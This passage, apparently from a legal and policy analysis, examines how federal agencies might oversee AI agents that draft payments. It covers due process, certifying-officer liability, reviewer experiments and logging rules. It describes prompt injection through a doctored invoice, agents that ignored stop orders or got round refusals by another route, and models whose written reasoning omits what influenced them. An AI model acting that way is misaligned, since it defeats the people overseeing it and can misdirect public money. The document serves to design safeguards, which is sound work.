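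Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron made a broader objection in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). Congress gives agencies wide powers partly because their staff have expertise, so an agency weakens the justification for those powers if it turns its judgments over to software its staff do not understand. This is a good reason for Congress to be cautious, but it would be hard to win a lawsuit with it, because courts ask whether an agency followed the law in a particular case.

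### Reasons

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that denies a written request must generally give prompt notice and a brief statement of its grounds. A court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and it checks for a rational connection between the facts and the agency's choice. The court judges the decision by the reasons the agency relied on at the time, so government lawyers cannot defend it later with a better explanation.

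An AI agent can write a plausible explanation for every denial, but the explanation may not reflect what led to the denial. Suppose an agent denies a disability claim because it confused two patients, then writes that the medical evidence was insufficient. An official who read the file would probably catch the mistake. An official who finds the stated reason sound can adopt it, and the agency can then defend it as its own. If nobody reads the file, the agency may end up defending a reason that none of its officials considered.

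The printer company has more specific rights. If its invoice is defective, a statute on prompt payment gives the agency seven days to return it and explain why. The AI agent could draft that explanation. If the company then files a formal claim for the $4,200, a contracting officer must decide it in writing and state the reasons.

### Notice and a hearing

The Constitution forbids the government to take a person's property without due process of law, and benefits that someone already receives generally count as property. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out what a court should weigh when it decides how much process is due:

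- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much another safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

George Eldridge lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing. The Supreme Court ruled against him because disability decisions relied largely on written medical reports, and he could respond in writing first and have a full hearing later. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, because recipients might have nothing else to live on.

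In simplified form, an additional check is worthwhile if:

reduction in the error rate × harm from an error > cost of the check

If wrongly stopping a benefit does $3,000 of harm, and a check would lower the error rate from 5% to 1%, the check is worth up to 0.04 × $3,000 = $120 per case. Courts do not calculate this, and hardship is hard to value in dollars, but the formula shows why using an agent does not automatically justify fewer safeguards. Although an agent makes each decision cheaper, a check is worth more if the agent is less accurate than staff.

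Citron argues that this test undervalues safeguards for automated systems. A court compares the cost of having an expert examine the software with one person's benefits, so the examination looks too expensive. But the same flaw may have harmed thousands of others, and fixing it once would help them all.

A vendor can expect much less process. In *Lujan v. G & G Fire Sprinklers* (2001), California withheld money owed on public works contracts without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the subcontractor's ability to sue for breach of contract was enough to satisfy due process. The printer company would probably have no constitutional right to a hearing before the agent rejected its invoice.

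### Checking a computer match before acting on it

In 1988, Congress added a more specific safeguard to the Privacy Act for matching programs, in which agencies compare databases, such as benefit rolls and payroll records, to find people who receive benefits they should not. In a program the act covers, an agency may not cut someone's benefits because of a match until it has independently verified the information, told the person what it found, and allowed time to contest it, generally 30 days unless the program's rules set another period. To verify income, the agency must confirm the amount, when the person had it, and whether the person could actually use it. An agency's data integrity board can waive verification for a narrow class of highly reliable information.

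Verification is necessary because even an accurate match can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 1% of 100,000 recipients have an unreported job, and a match flags 90% of them, or 900 people, along with 2% of the other 99,000, or 1,980 people. About 69% of the people flagged would have done nothing wrong.

The act does not specify that a human must do the verifying. An agent could perhaps obtain a pay record from the employer and compare the dates. But if it just reread the same payroll database, it would repeat any error there, and the check would not be independent.

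Agencies screen payments through Treasury's matching service, Do Not Pay. It screened more than 2.3 billion records in fiscal year 2026, up from 641 million a year earlier, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs* (2026). People could not check that many records by hand, so they must focus their judgment on the matches.

The *Pre-Payment Fraud Prevention and Treasury Data Access Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill the House passed in June 2026, would loosen the rules for this service. A comparison by Treasury would no longer count as a matching program if Treasury returned a yes-or-no answer, the agency kept the data for at most 30 days, and the program requested no more than 20 records at a time. An AI agent could send batches of 20 all day, so the last condition may limit very little unless Treasury defines "at a time".

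In return, the bill would forbid users of the service from acting against a person solely because of a match. Users would also have to make "an independent judgment" about whether to certify a payment. The bill calls these users individuals, which suggests its drafters were thinking of humans. The bill was on the Senate's floor list for December 3, according to Newsroom America's *Senate Floor Today* (2026).

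Another bill would let agencies delay a payment that carries a high risk of fraud. It passed the House on June 10, according to LeadingAge's *Legislation Targeting Fraud in Federal Financial Assistance Passes the House* (2026). The bill assigns the finding of risk to "an official designated by the head of the agency", so an AI agent could flag a payment, but an official would have to make the finding.

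### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency let software decide fraud cases, with safeguards that mostly did not work in practice. In October 2013, it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to look for fraud. MiDAS followed fixed rules and had no language model. It compared what workers and employers had reported and sent the worker a questionnaire when the figures conflicted. A worker who did not answer within about ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud.

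The comparison was often faulty. MiDAS sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over three months, so someone who had worked in January and lost the job in February appeared to have earned money while claiming benefits. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and the state collected it from wages and tax refunds.

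The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the automatic findings and concluded that about 93% were wrong. A wider review covered findings from October 2013 to August 2015.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure how much the employees helped. But the 44% error rate shows that some human involvement was not enough to make the findings reliable.

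Grant Bauserman and two other workers sued the agency in 2015, arguing that it had taken their property without due process. The courts first had to decide whether they had sued in time. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals' opinion in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency*, the state's supreme court held in 2019 that Bauserman and Teddy Broe had sued in time but Karl Williams had not.

In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) allowed the claim for damages to go ahead. The 4–3 ruling let about 40,000 workers sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). Under the ruling, people can recover damages for violations of the state constitution unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has provided an adequate remedy. The Institute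 for Justice's *Michigan* adds that the state cannot use governmental immunity as a defense. The court did not decide whether MiDAS had violated the workers' rights. Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement in October 2022.

Victims of a similar federal system would probably find it harder to get damages. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) contrasts *Bauserman* with *Egbert v. Boule*, in which the US Supreme Court all but ended damages claims based directly on the federal Constitution unless Congress has authorized them. A federal claimant could still appeal and ask a court to restore the benefits.

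MiDAS partly supports both sides of the academic debate. Coglianese and Lehr can point out that the workers relied on an ordinary due process claim and needed no special law on algorithms. But it took the workers seven years to establish that they could seek damages, and the state had already taken money from people who had done nothing wrong.

### Who can certify a payment

The law is most explicit about human responsibility for government payments. Under the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials*, a certifying officer is responsible for the information in a payment voucher and its supporting records, the calculation, and the payment's legality. If the payment is improper because the certificate was inaccurate, the officer must repay it. *Relief from Liability*, a training document from Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which sends out most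 federal payments, describes this liability as automatic. An officer who is not at fault has to ask for relief afterwards.

Software cannot serve as a certifying officer, because the U.S. Treasury's *Requirements For Scheduling Payments Disbursed By The Bureau Of The Fiscal Service* defines certifying officers as government employees. They must pass an exam, and their designation lasts one year. A different person, the data entry operator, creates the payment request in Treasury's system. The operator may be a contractor but cannot also be the certifying officer. For large batches, an agency can submit a file of payments, and the certifying officer then signs a summary.

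These rules restrict the version of the invoice agent that releases payments. It can add the $4,200 to a batch without anyone looking at the invoice, but a certifying officer must still sign for the batch. The agency must not lend the agent the officer's electronic credential, just as it must not lend it a clerk's login. The officer's signature is the last good chance to stop a mistake. Treasury warns that it cannot hold or cancel an electronic payment once the agency has submitted it, because processing follows so quickly.

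### When an officer can rely on software

The head of GAO, the Comptroller General, may relieve an officer of liability if the officer relied on official records and could not have discovered the truth "by reasonable diligence and inquiry". The Comptroller General may also relieve an officer who acted in good faith if no law specifically prohibited the payment and the government received something of value in return, which it would not have if the money went to a thief. The Comptroller General may also deny relief if the agency did not try hard enough to recover the money. The Justice Department has argued since 1991 that GAO, which is part of the legislative branch, cannot constitutionally relieve executive officials, but Treasury's training still describes relief through GAO.

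GAO's *Comments on NSF Employee's Indebtedness Waiver* (1994) illustrates the first ground. A National Science Foundation employee entered the code for the Aerospace Research Corporation instead of the Aerospace Corporation, so the payment system sent $115,691 to the wrong company, which later filed for bankruptcy. The certifying officer had verified the total, as agency procedure required, but had not compared the names.

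GAO granted the officer relief. The officer handled 3,000 to 4,000 payments a month, and GAO considered examining the documents behind each one an undue burden. Someone who did nothing else for 160 hours a month would have had 2.4 to 3.2 minutes per payment. With no reason to suspect a failure, the officer could rely on the automated system and the employees who ran it.

That reliance has to be reasonable. GAO (1989) considered software that corrected addresses on government checks and repeated the standards GAO had set for automated payments in 1977. Since nobody inspects each transaction, the evidence must show that the system as a whole makes accurate and legal payments. Officials need information showing that the system is working properly. Someone must review it at least once a year and check major changes between reviews.

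Applied to the invoice agent, these decisions suggest the following results.

| What went wrong | The officer's chance of relief |
| --- | --- |
| An employee put the wrong bank account in the vendor register, and the agent copied it | Good, because this closely resembles the 1994 case |
| A doctored invoice changed the bank account, although the agency had tested and reviewed the agent | Uncertain, because the officer would have to explain why the system took an account number from an invoice |
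| The vendor replaced the model in March, and nobody tested the new one | Poor, because GAO expects a check after a major change |
| Clerks had reported several false drafts, and the officer kept signing | Very poor, because the officer had reason to suspect a failure |

The older decisions are an imperfect guide to cases involving agents. The foundation's system copied a human error, and the same code would have produced the same payee every time. An agent can process one invoice correctly and the next one wrongly, so a yearly review of an agent is weaker evidence. Prompt injection is also a well-known danger, so an officer who let the agent take bank details from invoices could hardly argue that the theft was unforeseeable.

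The agency also cannot remove this liability by agreement. In the 1989 case, Treasury proposed an agreement with other agencies to protect its own officials, and GAO said the agreement would be void because a statute determines who is liable. By the same reasoning, the invoice agent's vendor could promise to reimburse the government for bad payments, but that promise would not change the certifying officer's duties under the statute. Changing an official's job title would not avoid the liability either. In *Clarence Maddox*, a case about improper payments for bottled water, GAO applied the certifying officer's standard to a disbursing officer who had in effect done the certifying.

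The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Statute of Limitations and Amounts to Repay* explains that the government generally has three years to charge a loss to an officer's account, unless the officer committed fraud or another crime.

The House bill on Do Not Pay would also make certifying officers responsible for ensuring that the agency has completed a set of checks before certification, including whether the bank account is open and belongs to the payee or someone the payee has validly designated. That check could stop a payment to a thief's account even if the AI agent had accepted a fraudulent invoice.

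## When a person must approve, and whether approval works

A certifying officer must sign for each batch of payments but can do so without opening any of the invoices. The payments office must therefore still decide when an employee should look at the invoice agent's work. OMB's M-25-21 requires human oversight only for high-impact AI, so that decision is largely up to the office. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that keeping "a human in the loop" is becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI, but doubts that a reviewer is enough to preserve accountability. Recent experiments support that doubt, at least when reviewers have to work fast.

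### Before, during or after

An employee can approve each payment before it goes out, watch the agent and stop it if something looks wrong, or review payments afterwards.

| | Approval before each action | Supervision with power to stop | Review afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Enough to check each payment before it is due | Attention for a whole shift, and a quick reaction | Hours or days for a difficult case |
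| Information | The original invoice, the contract and the registered bank account | Live totals and alerts about unusual payments | A complete record of what the agent read and did |
| Competence | Recognizing a false invoice | Knowing what a normal day looks like | Reconstructing what went wrong |
| Authority | Refusing a payment without having to justify the delay | Stopping the agent without asking anyone | Recovering money and restricting the agent |

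A reviewer who must approve an agent's action needs information from a source other than the agent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists "an independent basis for judgment" among the requirements for oversight, and a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary of an invoice does not have one.

A reviewer's authority also depends on whether the software enforces the reviewer's decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and ignored an order to stop. A software practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent continued by another route. If a reviewer rejects the printer company's invoice, the financial system should therefore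 block any new draft for the same invoice until an employee reopens it.

Review afterwards is the least suitable of the three for payments. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that it is insufficient for irreversible actions, including financial transactions, when the remaining risk to people's health, safety or rights is unacceptable. The printer company's $4,200 poses little threat to anyone's rights, but an auditor who finds the false payment a month later may be unable to get the money back, though they can still find the fault and prevent another loss.

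### Thirty-two seconds per payment

Suppose a large agency extends the invoice agent to all its vendors, and the agent prepares 2,000 payments a day. Three employees each have six working hours to review them:

3 × 6 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 2,000 payments = 32.4 seconds per payment

In that time, a reviewer has to open the invoice, compare it with the contract, confirm that someone recorded the work and check the bank account. If a proper check takes five minutes, three reviewers can do 216 a day, and the agency would need 28 reviewers to check every payment. In the 1994 case of the misdirected $115,691, GAO thought that examining the documents behind each payment would be an undue burden, although that officer could have spent roughly five times as long on each payment as these reviewers can.

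An experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what human approvers can do in half a minute. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals of supplier invoices. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report. The agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor, an approved recipient, and nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

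Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Four groups of 20 saw different amounts of information.

| What the reviewer saw | Median time | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action as well | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 90.0% |
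| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 85.8% |

The last group took about as long as the payments office can allow, and still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Its advantage over the group with the log could be due to chance. The larger improvement came with the extra information, which also took more time to read.

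If four of the agency's 2,000 daily payments were false and its reviewers did as well as the best group, about one false payment would get through each day. The reviewers would also reject about 280 legitimate payments, which someone would have to check again. The real numbers would probably differ, because volunteers who see a bad request half the time learn to expect one. Reviewers who see hundreds of good invoices for each false one may reject a smaller share of both.

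Supervising the agent instead of approving each payment saves labor but can lose money, because payments continue until the supervisor stops the agent. If the agent releases 2,000 payments over six hours, one goes out about every 11 seconds. A supervisor who takes ten minutes to notice a problem and stop the agent would let about 55 more payments through, worth $231,000 if each is for $4,200. The financial system could hold payments for an hour before sending them to Treasury, which would give the supervisor time to cancel them.

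### Choosing which payments a person sees

Reviewers would have more time if they saw fewer payments. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching oversight to an action's impact, so that low-risk steps may need only a log and a later check, while high-impact ones generally need a preview or explicit approval.

Suppose 1,400 of the 2,000 payments are for $1,000 or less, 500 are for more than $1,000 and up to $5,000, and 100 are for more than $5,000. Suppose also that 60 of the payments up to $5,000 go to a new vendor or a recently changed bank account. The same three employees could then choose among these rules.

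| Payments a person checks | Number a day | Time for each | What can slip through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of them | 2,000 | 32 s | Anything a hurried reviewer misses |
| Those above $1,000 | 600 | 1 min 48 s | A stream of false $999 invoices |
| Those above $5,000 | 100 | 10 min 48 s | The printer company's doctored $4,200 invoice |
| Those above $5,000, and any to a new vendor or changed account | 160 | 6 min 45 s | A known vendor's invoice for work nobody did |
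| The same, plus 56 others chosen at random | 216 | 5 min | Most such invoices, until one lands in the sample |

A threshold based only on value is easy to exploit. A dishonest vendor can split a large bill into small ones, and anyone who learns the threshold can stay just below it. A limit on each vendor's monthly total would make splitting less profitable.

A second useful criterion is whether the payment can be reversed. If the agency overpays a printer company it has used for years, it can usually deduct the difference from the next invoice. If it sends the same amount to a thief's newly opened account, it may never recover the money, so a person should check a changed account even when the sum is small.

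The financial system, not the agent, should identify risky payments by comparing each account with the vendor register, because a hijacked agent could mark a theft as routine.

Random checks can catch some of the false invoices that look normal. With 56 checks among the remaining 1,840 payments, each payment has about a 3% chance of review. A vendor would have to send 23 false invoices, worth $96,600 at $4,200 each, before a reviewer was more likely than not to have opened at least one. The reviewer would also have to recognize the invoice as false.

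### When requests pile up

Yan's experiment tested whether people could do better by setting rules beforehand. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of these. The other seven went too far, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

One group had to approve or block every action. Its members spent about eight seconds on each and blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. Some of these decisions were matters of opinion. For example, 30 of the 34 people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action lowers the group's approval rate for excessive actions from 40% to 32%, which is still high.

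In a second group, an AI model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participants. It referred all seven excessive actions, and the participants approved 46% of them, so all the failures came from the human stage of the review.

A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some late recruits only to this group, so the comparison is not fully random. Still, a plausible lesson for the payments office is that a rule to ask someone about an unregistered bank account only postpones a decision that a rule never to pay one would settle.

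People may also become less careful as they review more requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic's August 2026 announcement about its agent for programmers, reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so that figure does not prove carelessness. The software vendor Hyrax describes stronger evidence from a test in which Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while an automated reviewer blocked 89% throughout.

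Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was justifying a product that replaces human approval with its own automated reviewer. It also left the new mode optional for its enterprise customers. Still, research on programmers cited in *Waypoint* (2026) supports the direction of the finding, associating repeated exposure to agents' code with more approvals and fewer comments. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that people read a plan more carefully than a stream of small requests. A payments office might get better judgment by having an employee approve a list of vendors and contracts each month.

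Poorly designed requests are also to blame. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31, the request did not show what the action would do. Some reports involved both.

Careful reviewers can miss problems too. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but did not look for the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident when they missed the defects as when they found them. Similarly, a payments clerk could check every line of a printer repair invoice against the contract without asking whether anyone had done the repair.

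A better display may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new interface that helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of the 303 participants noticed when attackers had compromised the agent.

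None of these experiments used trained payments staff, who know what a suspicious invoice looks like and have a professional reason to care, so the exact error rates may not carry over to a federal office. The fatigue probably does, because an experienced clerk would still have no more than 32 seconds.

### Oversight as a legal requirement

Governments relied on human reviewers well before they had AI agents. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some leave the final choice to an official's discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. For review to be meaningful, the reviewer must be competent, understand the system and have the authority to disagree with it.

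Green's main objection is that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies expect of them. The policies also give agencies a reason to adopt faulty software and a reviewer to blame when it fails. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then get democratic approval after a public review.

In an experiment in the Netherlands, however, participants showed no automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer despite signs that it is wrong. They saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told that an algorithm had made it, and others that a human expert had. But in a second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, whether from an algorithm or an expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.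 This pattern did not appear in a later experiment with civil servants, which took place soon after a national scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits. The scandal may have made officials more careful.

Officials may therefore trust a computer no more than they trust a colleague. This is only mildly reassuring, because a reviewer who gives both the same weight can still fail to check either properly. The selective pattern is a particular danger in benefits decisions, where a reviewer might question the agent's findings about some claimants and accept them about others.

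Green's demand for public approval would be excessive for printer invoices, but the demand for evidence is easy to meet. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a record of approvals and rejections cannot distinguish real review from rubber-stamping. The payments office could insert ten false drafts a week, with the financial system set to block their release, and count how many the reviewers approve. Airports test X-ray screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to scans. If reviewers missed 12 of 40 false drafts in a month, the office would know that its approval step was weak before a thief exploited it.

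### What citizens think they have lost

The public may want officials to stay involved even where software makes fewer mistakes. For *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) surveyed 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each person read three short descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare and bail. Some versions described human officials, and others AI that did routine tasks and brought clear benefits. Three more versions kept the benefits but added a drawback: the government would become dependent on AI, people could not fully contest its decisions, or its reasoning was opaque.

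Reading about the benefits alone raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also made people feel less in control. The drawbacks had a much stronger effect. After reading about dependence on AI, 81.6% felt a lack of control, compared with 45.4% after reading about human officials. Reading about any of the drawbacks lowered trust below its level for human officials, and about two-thirds of respondents then wanted the government to use less AI.

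The descriptions were hypothetical, and reading about a danger will worry people. Wuttke and colleagues also did not test whether adding a human reviewer would restore the sense of control. But their results suggest that citizens care about whether the government could still manage without the software and whether someone can reverse a decision, and an employee who approves 2,000 payments a day does little to ensure either.

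### The officials' disagreement of October 2026

Federal officials disagreed about human review at a conference in Washington on October 21, 2026, according to Will. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said the department lacked the staff and contract support to keep a human in the loop, and called the idea "untenable". He wanted agents to "do the work, and then report back to us".

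Rojas attached conditions to this. The agents would have "minimal privileges", and the department would continuously monitor its networks and tools. It would let agents run without a person only after a careful risk analysis and with a buffer zone in its network.

Ajay Phogat, senior adviser to the CIO at Customs and Border Protection, favored human review and stressed that AI already poses a serious threat to security. Phogat compared the situation to handing a child a gun, and said that whoever does so is "still responsible for the consequences".

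Rojas's point about resources is strong. In the payments example, three people cannot properly check 2,000 payments, and a rule that relies on them to do so may be worse than no rule. But a shortage of reviewers does not make an agent any safer. Network monitoring may reveal that an agent has contacted an unfamiliar server, while a false payment sent from a valid account to a listed vendor would look like ordinary traffic. Reporting afterwards also suits work that someone can undo, such as sorting help-desk requests, better than it suits payments.

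Phogat's comparison is a good argument that officials remain responsible for what they let an agent do. It does not show that a reviewer would catch the agent's mistakes, or where an agency that has lost staff would find reviewers. It also partly supports Rojas's proposal, because the surest way to prevent the accident in the comparison is to withhold the gun. An agency could follow both positions by limiting what every agent can do and keeping its few reviewers for actions that it cannot reverse.

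### What approval adds to limits on permissions

Hossain and colleagues also tested a safeguard that works without a person. Their software tracked where the contents of each file had come from and blocked any action that broke the user's instructions or that it could not verify. They tried it on agents running on two small AI models, with 120 attacks on each. The safeguard reduced the number of harmful actions the agents carried out from 52 to 6 on one model and from 58 to 7 on the other. The number of legitimate tasks they completed, out of 120, fell slightly, from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106.

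These figures are not directly comparable with the volunteers' error rates, because the tests were different. The safeguard also depends on complete records. When some records were missing, the agents finished only 76.7% of their legitimate tasks. An agency whose invoice agent uses a vendor's model and another agency's register may well be missing some records. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person, with a note of what is missing, instead of blocking them all.

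Limits on an agent's permissions should therefore come before human approval. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarizes a comparison of ways to oversee agents, which found that the method affected how many problematic actions people faced more than it affected their ability to correct them. If the financial system takes bank details only from the vendor register, no reviewer has to spot a thief's account number among 2,000 others. Approval cannot make up for giving an agent's account too many permissions, particularly if the agent's own software determines when approval is needed. The financial system itself has to require approval so that a hijacked agent cannot skip it.

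A reviewer is most useful for questions that no fixed rule can settle. The financial system can check that the printer company's account is the registered one and that $4,200 matches the contract, but not whether someone repaired the printer or only signed a form. A clerk with 216 payments to check instead of 2,000 would have time to phone the office that uses the printer and ask.

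## Logs, records and the bodies that enforce the rules

Suppose that three months after the agency paid the $4,200, a clerk phones the office that uses the printer and learns that nobody repaired it. The payments office must then find out why the invoice agent drafted the payment and who approved it. It can do that only if someone recorded the right details and nobody has deleted them. Federal law requires agencies to log activity for security and to preserve public records, while privacy law limits what they may keep about people. These duties have different purposes and time limits, so a log that satisfies one can be useless for another. Most of the bodies that check compliance can investigate and criticize an agency, but few can force it to change.

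### What an investigator needs

Seven details would let an investigator reconstruct what the agent did.

| What to record | For the printer invoice | What it helps to establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | The clerk's request, and the agent's standing instructions as they read that day | What the agency told the agent to do |
| Material read | The invoice, including any hidden line, and the contract file | Whether a stranger could have steered the agent |
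| Model version | The exact model and its settings | Whether this was the model the agency had tested |
| Tool calls | Each lookup in the vendor register, with the reply | Whether the agent checked the bank account |
| Credential | The token naming the agent and the clerk | On whose authority the agent acted |
| Approval | Who approved the draft, when, and what the screen displayed | Whether a person had the facts |
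| Result | The amount, the account and the financial system's response | What happened to the money |

An agent's log entries will probably come from several systems, so they need a shared identifier. *Observability / Structured Logging*, an unofficial guide to security controls, recommends one that links the prompt, the sources retrieved, the tools called and the policy decision. Without a shared identifier, an investigator has to match entries by time, which is hard if the agent was working on 30 invoices at once.

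If an agent's log leaves out the text of an invoice, an investigator can see that the agent submitted the wrong account number but not the hidden line that supplied it. Running the agent again may not reveal the cause, because its answers vary and the vendor may have replaced the model.

In Nextgov/FCW's *3 priorities for federal CISOs in the agentic era*, Larry Kovalsky of Netskope gives a similar list and adds the limits the agent crossed. He writes that most agencies have no playbook for incidents caused by an agent, but he cites no survey, and his company sells security products.

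### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

The invoice agent could also write an explanation of each payment, such as "I confirmed the bank account against the vendor register." If the log of tool calls contains no lookup, that explanation is false. Explanations of why the agent made a choice are harder to test. A language model generates them the same way it generates any other text, and they can leave out what influenced the choice.

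In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and examined cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may mention such influences more often. But an investigator cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it omits something that influenced the answer.

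CISA takes a similar view of AI tools that analyze logs. Its Logging Reference Architecture, published in August 2026 to guide agencies, treats their output as derived data, not an authoritative record of events, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*. CISA wants agencies to keep the link between that output and the original record so that people can challenge the result. The same approach would suit an agent's explanation of its own actions. The explanation is worth keeping as a lead, since an investigator can use a note that "the vendor confirmed its new account" to work out which document to open.

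The agent must also be unable to edit or delete the log. Otherwise, an agent told to free up storage could destroy evidence without intending to hide it.

### What the security rules require

The audit and accountability family in NIST's catalogue of security controls requires an agency to choose which events to log (AU-2), generate the entries (AU-12), protect them from tampering (AU-9) and keep them for a set period (AU-11). Under AU-3, each entry must establish what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome and who or what was involved. The entry "invoice agent created draft payment, 7:14 p.m., succeeded" nearly meets this standard, but it contains neither the instruction nor the invoice. AU-10, the non-repudiation control, is only in the high baseline, so the payments office would have to add it to its moderate-impact system.

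OMB changed the wider logging rules on May 22, 2026. A 2021 memorandum had told agencies to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 in cheaper storage. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, by OMB's director (Vought, 2026), rescinded that memorandum, describing some of its requirements as "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies". Agencies must now keep logs searchable for immediate use for six months and retrievable, with some preparation if needed, for a year. The rules cover systems that contractors run for an agency but exclude national security systems. CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* reports that at least one analyst feared the new memorandum could have harmful results.

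The memorandum requires logs that let investigators determine which identity performed an operation, which data it read, changed or destroyed, and whether anyone's privileges changed. These requirements help identify the credential used and the result, but they do not mention prompts or model versions. The memorandum warns that attackers use AI and discusses how agencies can use it to monitor and investigate their networks, but it does not cover logging what an agency's own AI does.

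CISA's architecture fills much of that gap. Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, reports that agencies should log users' prompts, system prompts (the model's standing instructions), model outputs, agents' decisions and actions, and the model's lineage, with enough context to distinguish normal behavior from manipulation. Barmettler works for Swish, a company that sells assessments of agencies' readiness for the new rules. Barmettler's list doesn't explicitly include the documents an agent reads. A doctored invoice is neither a user's prompt nor a system prompt, so the payments office should also log the invoices its agent reads.

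Agencies must follow the architecture by fixed deadlines, counted from its publication on August 20. Their logging plans were due on November 18, 2026. Each system must then reach successive levels of a maturity scale.

| Deadline | Level | Share of a system's hardware and software with usable logs | How long logs must last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 18, 2026 | 1 | 50% | Retrievable for 6 months |
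| February 16, 2027 | 2 | 80% | Retrievable for 12 months |
| July 6, 2027 | 3 | 90% | Searchable for 3 months, retrievable for 12 |

An agency could reach Level 3 even if the invoice agent were in the remaining 10%. Barmettler also points out that a system can earn a Level 3 rating for retention, the last column, and still break the rule, because the memorandum separately requires logs to be searchable for six months.

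Storage costs are a weak reason to log less about an agent. If a full record of one invoice takes 200 kilobytes, records for 2,000 invoices a day add up to about 100 gigabytes over 250 working days, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Searching the records and controlling who can read them will probably cost more than storing them.

A one-year retention period for security logs is too short for payments, though. If the agent drafts a false payment in January 2027 and an auditor questions it in March 2028, the agency may already have deleted the log. The government generally has three years to charge a loss to the certifying officer, who might need that log to prove that relying on the agent was reasonable.

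### The National Archives' guidance

The Federal Records Act could require the agency to keep the log longer. It covers recorded information that an agency makes or receives in its business and that is worth preserving, either as evidence of what the government did or for its content. An agency may destroy a federal record only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. Agencies generally have to keep financial transaction records, for example, until six years after the final payment.

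On August 21, 2026, the National Archives explained how the act applies to AI. Using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. An agency has to ask whether it relied on the material to make a decision, used it in official business, circulated it, integrated it into an agency system, controlled it, or needs it for business or legal reasons. An employee who asks a chatbot background questions and never uses the answers probably hasn't created a record.

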